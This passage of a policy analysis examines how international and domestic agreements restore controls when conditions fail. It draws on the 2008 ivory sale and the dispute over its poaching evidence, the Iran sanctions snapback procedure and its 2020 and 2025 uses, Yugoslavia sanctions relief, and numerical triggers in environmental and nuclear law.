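Hsiang and Sekar estimated that PIKE jumped by 0.13, with a standard error of 0.05, from an average of 0.34 before the sale. The proportional rise in poaching is larger than the rise in PIKE. At a PIKE of 0.34, rangers find about 52 poached elephants for every 100 other carcasses. At 0.47 they find about 89, or 72 per cent more. After allowing for slightly fewer natural deaths in 2008, Hsiang and Sekar put the increase at 66 per cent. They also estimated that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent.

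The estimate stayed between about 0.12 and 0.16 under different assumptions about trends. When the researchers used only two or three years on either side of the sale, it was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. They had only annual data. CITES holds monthly figures but declined to release them, citing its agreements with the countries that collect them. The published data therefore cannot show whether poaching rose before or after the July decision.

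CITES's own experts rejected the study. In *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016), the group that reviews both systems argued that PIKE had climbed gradually from 2006 to a peak in 2011, apart from a dip in 2009. It said Hsiang and Sekar had found a jump only because they gave a site with a handful of carcasses as much weight as a site with hundreds. The group also listed other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and rising Chinese demand for luxury goods, and concluded that the study should not inform CITES policy.

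The economists Do, Levchenko and Ma reached a similar view by a different method in *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*. They split the sites by size and found the jump only in the smaller ones. Seven large sites accounted for just over half of the illegally killed elephants in the data, so a jump confined to small sites is weak evidence of a rise in total poaching. They also found that reclassifying seven carcasses at the very smallest sites from illegal to legal, out of nearly 1,000 found in 2008, was enough to make the jump statistically insignificant. They thought such a shift in classification was plausible because a large European grant had paid for training around that time.

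Hsiang and Sekar answered the advisory group in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016), which Kenya submitted for a coalition of African governments. They argued that weighting each observation by that year's carcass count biases the result, because poaching itself raises the count. When they gave each site a constant weight, based on its average count, the jump was 0.128, almost exactly the original figure. They also checked the rival causes. Shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain the jump, and Chinese sales of gold and diamonds did not jump in 2008. They added that they had never called the sale the only cause.

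Prices are another check. Do and colleagues had 4,873 records of raw ivory prices and saw no marked change in 2008, in Africa or in China. That is consistent with Hsiang and Sekar's theory, in which extra demand pushes the price up while easier smuggling pushes it down. But *The price elasticity of African elephant poaching* (Do, Levchenko and colleagues, 2021) later estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price increases the supply of illegal ivory by only 0.4 per cent. At that rate, if higher demand alone had caused 66 per cent more poaching, prices would have had to more than double, and a rise that large would probably have shown up in the price records. If the sale did increase poaching by that much, easier laundering of illegal ivory probably accounts for a good part of the increase.

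Later research has not settled the question. Hauenstein and colleagues studied 53 African sites from 2002 to 2017 and found that poaching followed the price of ivory from year to year, and was worse where corruption and poverty were worse. They estimated that poachers killed over 10 per cent of the elephants at these sites in 2011 and under 4 per cent in 2017. They did not test whether the 2008 sale affected poaching. *State-space models reveal a continuing elephant poaching problem in most of Africa* dates the start of the wave of poaching to around 2007, which fits the advisory group's account slightly better than Hsiang and Sekar's.

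The evidence for a sudden jump in poaching in 2008 looks too weak to count as proof, mainly because it depends heavily on small sites and a few carcasses. But the critics have not shown that the sale was harmless. Poaching did rise in those years, and a modest effect from the sale would be very hard to detect in data like these.

### Who should have to prove what

The stop clause in the elephant entry requires "proven" harm. Suppose the 2008 sale had been a continuing trade and a government had asked the Standing Committee to halt it. The best evidence of harm would not have appeared until 2016, and CITES's advisers would have told the committee to disregard it, so the trade would almost certainly have continued.

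It is hard to see what evidence could meet such a clause. MIKE would need to record a large, sudden rise at both large and small sites, in a year with no drought, financial crisis or change in ranger training. Experts would then have to agree on the cause. A clause that can be met only in those circumstances gives neighbouring countries very little protection.

The alternative is to require governments that want the trade to show that it should continue. CITES discussed this while trying to write a standing procedure for ivory decisions, the effort that lapsed in 2016. CITES's *Decision-Making Mechanism for a Process of Trade in Ivory* (2013) lists the suggestion that countries that want to sell should be able to show that their herds are stable or growing, and well managed. The Secretariat's starting assumption was that trade should stop whenever CITES requirements were no longer met. Namibia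 also wanted fixed prerequisites, but as a way to sell ivory without asking the Conference each time.

Under such a rule, the disagreement over 2008 would have stopped the trade rather than letting it continue, because the sellers could not have shown that it was harmless while experts were divided. The two rules lead to the same result when the evidence is clear. But evidence about poaching is rarely clear, so who bears the burden of proof may determine the outcome before anyone collects data.

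Putting the whole burden of proof on exporters would amount to a ban, because nobody could prove from MIKE data that a sale had no effect at all on poaching across Africa. An exporter can reasonably be asked to prove things within its reach, such as the size of its herd and the origin of every tusk. For harm elsewhere, a numerical limit would work better than a test of causation. Trade might stop if PIKE at a named group of sites, under a named method, stayed a set amount above its baseline, whatever the reason. Like any outside condition, this could stop blameless exporters from trading, but they would know the limit in advance, and the committee could act without waiting for economists to agree on the cause.

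### Inspecting Iran

The Iran nuclear deal set numerical limits, such as a 300-kilogram cap on enriched uranium. Inspectors only had to measure the stock and compare it with the cap. They did not have to establish why the stock had grown or what would have happened without the deal. The IAEA reported to its governing board every quarter, while CITES gets its elephant figures once a year and considers them some time after that.

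For a time, monitoring of Iran's nuclear limits worked well. From July 2019 the IAEA verified that some of Iran's nuclear activities exceeded the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025). Iran did not dispute the IAEA's measurements in its defence, and argued that the remaining parties had not done enough to preserve its benefits from the deal after the United States left.

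Resolution 2231 also set a much lower standard of proof than the elephant entry did. A state in the deal could complain about anything it "believes constitutes significant non-performance", without first proving its case to the Security Council. The inspectors' figures still mattered, because other governments could use them to judge whether a complaint was reasonable.

Iran began to restrict the inspections in 2021, when it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more power to investigate undeclared sites. The agency kept its narrower rights under Iran's older inspection agreement, which cover declared nuclear material. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency no longer monitored some of the deal's other restrictions, including a ban on certain activities that could help develop a nuclear explosive. While Iran had openly broken its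 enrichment limits, nobody outside Iran could verify whether it was complying with these other restrictions.

Restoring access does not fully repair such a gap. An inspector who returns after two years can count the centrifuges in a hall, but cannot easily tell how many more the country has built and stored elsewhere. The old baseline becomes less reliable as the gap gets longer.

### What to do when the evidence stops

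The Iran deal dealt with part of this problem by making inspection a separate commitment. Once Iran stopped applying the protocol, another party could complain about that without proving what had happened at the sites. But the loss of access did not start a deadline or trigger any automatic consequence. Iran kept its relief from UN sanctions for more than four years after it started cutting back inspections.

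A better clause would treat the condition as failed if the party that benefits from the looser rule blocks the monitor or withholds its data, and does not put this right within a set period, say 90 days. Otherwise, a party that expects a bad report is better off preventing it.

The same rule would be unfair when the gap in the data has another cause. MIKE depends on outside donors, and the parties have told the Secretariat to explore alternatives, including crowdfunding. If the money ran out, Botswana would not be at fault. Other countries can also leave gaps. Equatorial Guinea first supplied MIKE data in the 2023 round, about two decades after the programme began collecting them, and the number of Asian countries reporting fell from 13 to 11 between 2022 and 2023. If missing data always ended the trade, a government that opposed ivory sales could end them by withholding its own data.

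In those cases a pause seems more sensible than a full reversion. New shipments would wait until the data resumed, and the looser rule would formally remain in place until a fixed date. The pause would hurt exporters somewhat, but it would give them a reason to help pay for the monitoring.

### How many failed tests should it take?

Even a well-funded monitor makes mistakes, so the drafters must decide how many failing results should restore the control. Suppose a monitor runs a pass-or-fail test once a year, whether of poaching levels, a uranium stock or the defences around an AI capability. When the condition holds, the test wrongly reports a failure 5 per cent of the time. When the condition has failed, the test detects it 80 per cent of the time. Assume for now that each year's error is independent of the last.

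If one failed test is enough to restore the controls and the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding false alarms for ten years while the condition holds is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40 per cent chance of at least one wrongful reversion, which is high for a party deciding whether to invest in compliance. Each test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real failure, so real failures come to light quickly, after 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 tests on average.

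The drafters could instead require two failed tests in a row. The chance of false alarms in any two consecutive years is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Ten years contain nine such pairs, so the chance of a wrongful reversion over the decade is about 2 per cent. But the average wait to detect a real failure rises to (1 + 0.8) ÷ 0.8², or about 2.8 tests.

Much of that delay is avoidable. The monitor could repeat a failed test within a few weeks, and the control would return only if the second test failed too.

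| Rule for restoring the control | Chance of a wrongful reversion in ten years | Average wait to catch a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| One failed yearly test | 40% | 1.25 yearly tests |
| A failed yearly test and a failed repeat within weeks | 2.5% | About 1.6 yearly tests |
| Failed yearly tests two years running | 2% | About 2.8 yearly tests |

False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If the condition has a 2 per cent chance of failing in its first year, the single-test rule has a 4.9 per cent chance of raising a false alarm that year and a 1.6 per cent chance of raising a correct alarm, so about three out of four reversions would be mistakes.

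Assuming independent errors is optimistic, especially when the test is repeated soon. If new training leads rangers to classify more carcasses as illegal kills, PIKE will still be too high next year, and a second test on the same data will repeat the first one's mistake. A long drought could hide real poaching for several years. A second test is much more useful if it uses different evidence, such as an aerial count of the herd or a check of seizure records.

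The acceptable delay in detecting a failed condition depends on how much can go wrong in the meantime. A rule that took 2.8 years to detect a failure would be no use for the saiga horn quota, which could be used up long before then.

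## What starts the return of controls

When a condition fails, someone must act to restore the controls, unless the agreement makes their return automatic. In the Iran deal, a single state could act. In the 1995 sanctions relief for Yugoslavia, appointed officials had that power. Where the return is automatic, a date, a number or an event triggers it.

A party with the power to restore controls may abuse it by restoring them while the condition still holds, usually for some other purpose, or may fail to restore them after the condition has failed. Rules that restore controls automatically are supposed to remove both risks, but most of them still depend on a person at some step.

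### The Iran procedure, day by day

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* let any "JCPOA participant State" start the return of sanctions on Iran by complaining to the Council. Paragraph 10 lists all eight participants, including the European Union and Iran, but the EU could not complain because it is not a state. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, points out that this probably made little difference, because France, Germany and the United Kingdom could each complain. On a plain reading, Iran could also have complained about American or European conduct, but a complaint could only bring back sanctions on Iran.

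Paragraphs 11 to 13 set the timetable:

- Day 0: a participant state notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to significant non-performance of the deal.
- Days 1 to 10: any Council member may table a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
- After day 10: if nobody has tabled a draft, the Council's president must do so. The presidency rotates among the members each month.
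- By day 30: the Council votes on the draft.
- Until the end of day 30: the complaining state can tell the Council that the issue is resolved, and the relief then continues.
- Midnight GMT after day 30: if the Council has not adopted a resolution to continue the relief, the six earlier resolutions apply again.

The 10-day and 30-day periods both run from the notification, so they overlap. For the European complaint of 28 August 2025, day 10 was 7 September and day 30 was 27 September, and the sanctions returned at 00:00 GMT on 28 September. An early vote would not have brought them back sooner. If the Council rejects the draft on day 20, the complaining state still has ten days to settle the matter and withdraw its complaint.

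The controls return if the Council does not adopt a resolution, so a draft that never reaches a vote has the same effect as one that fails. Paragraph 12 adds "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", which would let the Council agree on something else, such as a delay, though the same members could veto that decision.

The withdrawal clause refers to one notifying state, but three states complained together in 2025. The resolution does not settle whether one of them could have withdrawn the complaint for all three.

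Paragraph 8 ended every provision of the resolution, including the trigger, ten years after the deal's Adoption Day, on 18 October 2025. Adoption Day fell 90 days after the Council endorsed the deal on 20 July 2015. Paragraph 9 cancelled the expiry if the old sanctions had already returned.

An end date protects the party that benefits from the relief, because it knows when the threat will be over, but it also puts pressure on the holders of the trigger to use it before it expires. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association said in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that if the three European governments had let the mechanism lapse, the Council would have been unlikely to put new pressure on Iran unless Iran clearly moved to build a weapon. The Europeans had offered Iran a six-month extension, which would have needed a new Council resolution,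 in return for talks and more openness about its nuclear programme.

### The reverse veto

A new sanctions resolution normally needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so Russia or China alone could have blocked one. Under Resolution 2231, the Council instead votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief, and a veto of that draft brings the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme brings attention*, report that some Council diplomats have called this "reversing the power of the veto".

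They also note that the draft can fail because too few members support it. Seven abstentions would leave it with at most eight votes, and the sanctions would return without a veto. This matters most to Germany, which could complain but has no veto. It would have needed either a permanent member willing to veto the draft or seven members unwilling to vote for the relief.

Galbraith uses "reverse veto" for something slightly different, a permanent member's power to keep an existing measure in force by vetoing its removal. The United States had that power over the original Iran sanctions while it negotiated the deal. Terminating the sanctions would ordinarily have ended that power, but the complaint procedure gave each permanent member much the same power for ten years. Governments wary of Iran therefore gave up less in 2015 than they would have in an ordinary termination.

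A veto can work for or against relief in the same document. When Iran wanted to buy sensitive nuclear goods, the deal's Joint Commission, a body of the participants, made a recommendation on each sale. The recommendation counted as approved by the Council unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. A veto of that resolution would have protected a sale the Commission had recommended. Drafters of a reversion therefore have to decide what happens if the voting body does nothing, and this may matter more than the required majority.

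### The dispute steps before a complaint

Under paragraph 36 of the deal, a government with a grievance had to take it first to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Any participant could then refer it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Either side of the dispute could also ask for a three-member Advisory Board, which had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion. The Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider that opinion.

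The total length of this process depends on which periods are counted. The deal refers to a "30-day process", which covers the Joint Commission's first 15 days and the 15 days for ministers or the board. The final five days bring the total to 35, the figure Galbraith gives. Her longer figure of 65 days includes the Council's own 30. Adding up every period in paragraph 36 gives 50, but this counts the same 15 days twice, because the board works alongside the ministers or instead of them.

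Galbraith calls 65 days a minimum in practice. The stages total 65 days if each takes its full time, though the last is "no more than" five days and could be shorter. The process can be much longer, because the participants can extend the Joint Commission's and the ministers' periods by consensus. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the dispute steps in January 2020. Later that month, the time limit was extended with no new deadline, according to Sievers and Daws.

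It is less clear whether a state had to go through these steps. Resolution 2231 only "encourages" the participants to resolve issues through them. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a complaint is supposed to describe the state's good-faith efforts to exhaust the process, but nobody is responsible for checking the description. The question mattered more as the expiry date approached, because if the steps were compulsory, a government starting afresh in 2025 had to begin by about mid-August to finish all 65 days in time.

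### The American attempt of 2020

Two years after it left the deal, the United States wanted to keep the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire in October 2020. On 14 August the Council rejected an American draft resolution to extend it. On 20 August Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance, and claimed that this notification started the 30 days.

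The American ambassador to the UN, Kelly Craft, set out the legal case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). Paragraph 10 names the United States as a participant, and Craft argued that this definition was fixed. She said the Council could have limited the trigger to states "currently" in the deal but had not, though it had clearly thought about limits, because it added the word "State" to keep the EU out. She also argued that the deal was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it broke no law and could not alter a Council resolution, which only the Council could change.

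In *What You Should Know about "Snapback"* (2020), Pickering, a former American ambassador to the UN, and Luers, another former American ambassador, argued that the United States could not trigger snapback because a country cannot end its participation in a deal and still claim a participant's rights. In 2018 the White House had said that President Trump was "terminating" American participation. John Bolton, then national security adviser, had said the United States was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". Pickering and Luers also argued that the resolution and the deal belong together, since the resolution includes the deal as an annex, and that the Americans had skipped the dispute steps. They further argued that the United States had not acted in good faith, since it had stopped meeting its obligations first and Iran's breaches had followed.

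The American reading fits the wording better, because a government named in the list is still named there after it changes policy. But the procedure was for complaints between participants, and it is hard to believe that the other governments meant to let a country that had left the deal end it for everyone else, so the opposing reading is closer to the purpose.

The Council never formally ruled on the question. According to Pickering and Luers, 13 of its 15 members opposed the American move, all but the United States and the Dominican Republic. Davenport says the Council's president told the Americans they could not use the mechanism because they were no longer participants. The president did not introduce a draft resolution to continue the relief.

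Craft's letter argued that the sanctions would return whether or not anyone tabled a draft resolution. This was correct if the complaint was valid, because paragraph 12 requires only that no resolution has been adopted. The president's refusal to table one could even have helped the Americans. The other members prevailed because they treated the complaint as having no effect, which meant that the 30 days had never begun.

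The United States declared in September 2020 that the UN sanctions were back. Almost no other government acted on this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. When the three European governments used the same trigger in 2025, they had to assume that the sanctions had not returned in 2020.

The reverse veto therefore kept a complaining state from being outvoted, but other governments could still refuse to recognise its complaint. The drafters could have reduced this risk by stating that a country loses the right to trigger the return of controls when it announces its withdrawal. A rule that only states performing their own commitments may complain would be much easier to obstruct, although it sounds fairer. Iran accused the remaining parties of failing to deliver the benefits it was due under the deal, and could have used such a rule to contest any complaint from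 them.

### Giving the trigger to an official

In November 1995 Bosnia, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (then Serbia and Montenegro) initialled the Dayton peace agreement. The next day the UN Security Council suspended its sanctions on Yugoslavia, on terms set out in Resolution 1022 (*Former Yugoslavia, U.N. Doc. S/RES/1022 (1995)*).

Paragraph 3 allowed two people to start the return of controls: the High Representative (the civilian official who oversaw the agreement) and the commander of the international force in Bosnia. Either could inform the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly" to meet their obligations. The suspension would then end on the fifth day after the Council received the report, unless the Council decided otherwise in light of the breach.

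The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Decides on Phased Lifting of Arms Embargo Against Former Yugoslavia* (1995). Britain's ambassador called the relief "a conditional reward" that the Council could take away at any time. Russia's representative called the resolution balanced and noted its provisions for reimposing sanctions.

Resolution 1022 also gave the permanent members a reverse veto. Once an adverse report arrived, any one of them could bring the sanctions back by vetoing a draft resolution to keep the suspension. But a permanent member could not start the process itself. A government that wanted the sanctions back first had to persuade the High Representative or the commander to report a failure.

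The two officials were not fully independent. Each could report only on matters within their own mandate, and only through the UN Secretary-General. The commander's information also had to come through "the appropriate political authorities", presumably the NATO governments that led the force. Those governments could probably have held back a military report they disliked.

Neither official appears to have used the trigger before the Council ended the sanctions permanently in October 1996, after Bosnia's first post-war elections. They had reasons to consider it. Resolution 1022 described compliance with the war crimes tribunal as essential to the peace agreement, yet Radovan Karadžić, whom the tribunal had indicted for genocide, remained president of the Bosnian Serbs until July 1996. That year the Peace Implementation Council, made up of the governments and agencies supervising the peace,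 warned again in its *PIC Florence Conclusions* that sanctions would return under Resolution 1022 if circumstances made it necessary. The threat may have helped to remove Karadžić, but the case also shows how long an official may tolerate a serious breach when the only penalty is to restore all the sanctions at once.

### Abuse and silence

A state can trigger the return of controls for reasons that have little to do with the condition. In 2020 Iran was exceeding its nuclear limits, as the United States complained, but the immediate purpose of the complaint was to preserve an arms embargo due to end that year under the nuclear deal. The low standard of proof in Resolution 2231 made this easier.

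The larger problem in practice was that governments waited to complain. IAEA inspectors confirmed in July 2019 that Iran had exceeded its limits, but no government still in the deal complained to the Council until August 2025. This was partly deliberate. Iran had said it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments, so a complaint risked losing what was left of the deal. A government can reasonably prefer a damaged agreement to none, but a party whose breaches go unanswered for six years has less reason to worry about committing another.

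An official is less likely to abuse the trigger because they have no arms sales or elections to consider. But they need the other side's cooperation for the rest of their job. The High Representative, for example, would still have needed Belgrade's help after ending Yugoslavia's sanctions relief.

Galbraith observes that a strictly worded condition gives the holder of a trigger little bargaining power, while a flexible one gives more. The flexible wording "failing significantly" allowed the two officials in Bosnia to threaten sanctions over many kinds of breach, and also to decide each time that the breach was not significant enough. A fixed limit, such as 300 kilograms of uranium, would have left them less room to do either.

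Under the Iran deal, an official could trigger the loosening of sanctions but not their return. An IAEA report was enough to end the old sanctions, but if the agency later found a problem, paragraph 4 of Resolution 2231 only asked it to report the problem to its own board and the Security Council. One argument for this asymmetry is that if an inspection report could have restored the sanctions by itself, Iran would have had more reason to keep inspectors out, and other governments more reason to pressure the agency over its findings.

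Another way to balance the two risks is to change how many states must complain before controls return. Suppose each of six states has a 30 per cent chance of complaining after a real failure, and a 3 per cent chance of complaining for reasons of its own while the condition holds. If they decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Who can start the reversion | Chance of silence after a real failure | Chance of abuse while the condition holds |
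|---|---|---|
| One named state | 70% | 3% |
| Any one of six states | 12% | 17% |
| Any two of six states | 42% | 1% |

If any one of six states can act, the chance that all stay silent is 0.7⁶ and the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.97⁶. These formulas assume that governments decide independently, which real governments do not. The three Europeans acted together, and Russia and China were unlikely ever to complain about Iran, so the gain from having six holders was smaller than the formulas suggest. Still, a rule requiring two states would have stopped the American attempt in 2020, which no other participant joined, and would have allowed the European complaint in 2025. It would have been harder to win support for that rule in Washington, where President Obama defended the deal partly by saying that America could restore the sanctions on its own.

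### A date

Giving the relief an end date is the simplest way to avoid relying on a holder. CITES does this in Resolution Conf. 9.24, its rules for moving species between lists. When the parties move a species off Appendix I based on a time-limited quota, the quota falls to zero when the period ends and stays there until they set a new one. An exporter that wants to renew the quota must send a proposal to the next Conference.

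This reversion is automatic. Nobody has to prove harm or call a vote, and slightly more than a third of the voters can keep the trade closed. But if a quota runs out between conferences, even exporters that have fully complied have to wait for the next conference.

The rule covers only quotas that were part of a move from Appendix I, so it does not apply to Kazakhstan's saiga horn. Copying the rule into the saiga annotation would have removed any doubt about when that trade ends.

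Before Dayton, the Security Council used dates to trigger the return of sanctions on Yugoslavia. In August 1994 the Yugoslav authorities closed the border with Bosnia to everything except food, medical supplies and clothing for humanitarian needs, in order to isolate the Bosnian Serbs. In return, *Resolution 943 (1994)* suspended restrictions on passenger flights to Belgrade, a ferry to Italy, and sporting and cultural exchanges. The suspension ran for 100 days, starting once international monitors had certified that the closure was effective.

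The Council renewed the relief four times. *Resolution 970 (1995)* renewed it for 100 days in January 1995. In April, Resolution 988 (*Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, U.N. Doc. S/RES/988 (1995)*) extended it to 5 July, and *Resolution 1003 (1995)* then extended it to 18 September, each time for about 75 days. *Resolution 1015 (1995)* gave Yugoslavia another six months, to 18 March 1996, but the Dayton arrangements replaced the relief in November 1995.

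Each renewal needed nine votes and no veto, so every few months any permanent member could end the relief by blocking its renewal, a reverse veto that required no complaint. None did. The April renewal passed by 13 votes to none with two abstentions, according to *Security Council resolution 988 (1995)*. But Yugoslavia had little security. An airline might resume flights with a 75-day permission, but hardly anyone would build a factory on that basis. Yugoslavia's representative, Dragomir Djokic, complained to the Security Council that the relief remained partial and very limited despite "consistently positive reports" from the monitors.

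Renewals also gave the Council a chance to correct the terms. By April 1995, helicopters were reportedly crossing the closed border. In Resolution 988, the Council asked for an investigation and stated that the permitted flights and ferries could carry goods, or fuel beyond their immediate needs, only by going through the sanctions procedures. It also required a monitoring report at least ten days before the relief expired, so that members would have recent evidence when they voted.

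The suspension could also end before its expiry date. From the start, if the Secretary-General reported that Yugoslavia was not keeping the border closed, the suspension would end on the fifth working day after his report unless the Council decided otherwise. Resolution 988 extended this trigger to cover substantial diversion of goods to the Bosnian Serbs through Croatia. Combining the two triggers made sense because the Secretary-General could act quickly on a clear breach, and if he stayed silent, the relief would still end within months unless the Council renewed it.

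### A number

A numerical trigger is harder to automate than a date, because somebody has to measure the number. Section 175A of the US Clean Air Act is an example from domestic law. When the air in a polluted area improves enough to meet a national standard, the state can ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reclassify the area, which relaxes some rules, including those for new factories. In exchange, the state must submit a plan to keep meeting the standard for at least ten more years, and later a second plan for the following ten.

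The plan must include contingency measures to correct any new violation promptly. These must include a commitment by the state to restore all the controls on that pollutant that were in its plan before the reclassification. This is useful in a reversion because everybody knows in advance which controls will return.

The return of controls is only partly automatic. The EPA does not require states to fully adopt the measures in advance, and plans often allow 18 months or two years to put them in place. The EPA must decide separately whether a violation returns the area to its old classification, and it has discretion over whether to make the state revise its plan. The ozone figure can also be late or disputed, because the standard uses a three-year average and a state can ask the EPA to leave out readings affected by wildfire smoke.

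The International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure, which the Commission accepted in 1994, lowers catch limits when evidence is missing. It calculates the limits from past catches and surveys of whale numbers. If about eight years pass without a new survey, the limit falls by roughly a fifth of its original level each year until it reaches zero. This gives governments that want to hunt whales a reason to pay for surveys, and the gradual cut gives them time to respond. The elephant entry, by contrast, lets trade continue when the evidence is poor.

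This rule is automatic on paper, since a fixed formula sets the catch limit. But the commission has never used it to allow commercial whaling, because the moratorium that took effect in the 1980s is still in place. Even if it did, a government could exempt itself from a catch limit by objecting, as Norway did with the moratorium. The whaling rule is therefore better evidence that such a formula can be written than that governments would obey it.

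### An event

India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so American law used to rule out most nuclear trade with it. The Hyde Act of 2006 let the President waive the relevant requirements. Under section 106, the waiver ends if India explodes a nuclear device after the Act's enactment.

The waiver ends only if the President determines that India has carried out a test, although its end is often described as automatic. The Act sets no deadline for that decision. A large underground explosion would be hard to ignore because seismic stations around the world would record it, but there might be doubt about a small one. India announced two very small tests on 13 May 1998, and seismologists abroad found no sign of them.

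India tested nuclear weapons on 11 May 1998, and two days later Bill Clinton imposed the sanctions that an earlier law required. By the autumn, Congress had given him the power to waive many of them. A legislature can soften its own automatic penalties when they become inconvenient. The Hyde Act clause is also limited because it would end only the American waiver, so Russia and France could continue to sell reactors to India.

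Resolution 1022 contained an event trigger that was stricter in one respect, because it omitted the words "unless the Council decides otherwise". If the Secretary-General reported that Yugoslavia had failed to sign the peace agreement on the agreed date while the other parties were ready to sign, the sanctions would return "automatically" from the fifth day. Their return still depended on the Secretary-General sending that report. Whether he would have done so was never tested, because Yugoslavia signed in December 1995.

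An event works best as a trigger when it is public and hard to dispute. A missed signature at a ceremony in Paris meets that test better than a small underground explosion. In both cases, the drafters could have reduced the risk of the event going uncertified by naming a second person who could certify it if the first did not do so within, say, ten days.

### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Speed | Who can block it | Main weakness |
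|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint by a state (Resolution 2231) | 30 days, plus about 35 for the earlier dispute steps | The complaining state, by withdrawing; the Council, with nine votes and no veto | One government's politics decide whether it happens, and nobody has clear authority to rule on a disputed complaint |
| Report by an official (Resolution 1022) | Fifth day after the Council receives it | The official, by not reporting; the Council, with nine votes and no veto | The official may tolerate breaches to keep the other side's cooperation |
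| End of a fixed period (CITES quotas) | Immediate | Two-thirds of the parties voting, by setting a new quota | Exporters that complied lose their trade too |
| End of a fixed period (Resolution 943 and its renewals) | Immediate; fifth working day after an adverse report | The Council, with nine votes and no veto | Short periods discourage investment |
| Air pollution above a standard (Clean Air Act) | Often 18 months to two years after a violation | State regulators, by delaying; the EPA has discretion over further steps | The state may still have to adopt the measures |
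| No recent whale survey (whaling commission) | Starts after about eight years, then takes about five | A government that objects to the catch limit | Never used to set commercial catch limits |
| Nuclear test by India (Hyde Act) | Immediate once the President makes the finding, but with no deadline for it | The President, by making no finding; Congress, by changing the law | Depends on one person and covers only American trade |

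## What came back when UN sanctions on Iran were restored

France, Germany and the United Kingdom are the only governments that have successfully used the Iran snapback. On 28 August 2025 their foreign ministers told the Security Council that Iran was in significant non-performance of the nuclear deal. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an independent group that follows the Council, they cited an enriched uranium stock of more than 8,400 kilograms, over 40 times the agreed limit. (The deal capped the stock at 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium.) Several hundred kilograms had reached 60 per cent purity, and inspectors could not account for them. The ministers also cited thousands of advanced centrifuges and Iran's restrictions on inspectors. Because they gave notice in August, the 30 days would run out before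 Russia took over the Council's presidency in October.

### The September votes

On 8 September South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the draft resolution that would have kept the old sanctions terminated, but delayed the vote while talks went on. The next day Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections, but it set no deadlines, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council apparently had to approve inspections.

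On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for the draft to continue sanctions relief, nine members voted against it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal by six months, to 18 April 2026. Their draft failed on 26 September, with every country voting as it had a week earlier. Slovenia's representative objected, saying an extension should come with precise conditions, and Sierra Leone's wanted dated steps, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

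Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reported that the sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return to 27 September and others to 28 September.

The reverse veto was unnecessary. The draft to continue sanctions relief got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even if France, the United Kingdom and the United States had abstained. Sanctions returned because the Council had to vote to keep the relief. Russia or China would have vetoed a resolution to restore sanctions.

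### The case against the snapback

Iran, Russia and China maintain that the sanctions never returned. They argue that the European notice was invalid and that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. *Letter dated 11 August 2025* (Polyanskiy, 2025) set out the Russian case before the Europeans acted. *UN Sanctions on Iran*, by Sedehi, a doctoral student in international law at Oxford, examines the three countries' arguments.

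Their best argument is that the Europeans skipped the dispute steps. The Europeans had begun those steps in 2020 but then suspended them, and Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never met on the complaint. Russia reads Resolution 2231 together with the deal, which is annexed to it, and concludes that a letter sent before the steps are complete is not a notification and does not start the 30 days. The British representative replied that the resolution requires only that a participant state notify the Council of an issue it believes to be significant non-performance.

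The Europeans had once used the same argument against Iran. Sedehi points out that when Iran began cutting back its commitments after the American withdrawal, they rejected its justification because it had not exhausted the dispute steps. This is awkward for them, though the two cases differ. Iran claimed a right to stop performing under paragraph 36 of the deal, which grants that right only at the end of the dispute steps. The Europeans relied on Resolution 2231, which only encourages states to use the dispute steps. Russia insists that Iran did exhaust them, so each side has applied the rule more strictly to its opponent than to itself or its friends.

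Polyanskiy also pointed out that paragraph 36 does not explain how the process starts, which days count or how a dispute moves from one stage to the next. He argued that the participants had to settle these points by consensus before anyone could use the paragraph. If he were right, Iran or Russia could have blocked every complaint by refusing to agree on procedure. Western governments are unlikely to have accepted this in 2015, when they had insisted on a trigger that Russia could not veto. Future drafters could still close the gaps by stating that the first stage begins on the day a complaint arrives and that each stage ends on time whether or not the relevant body has met.

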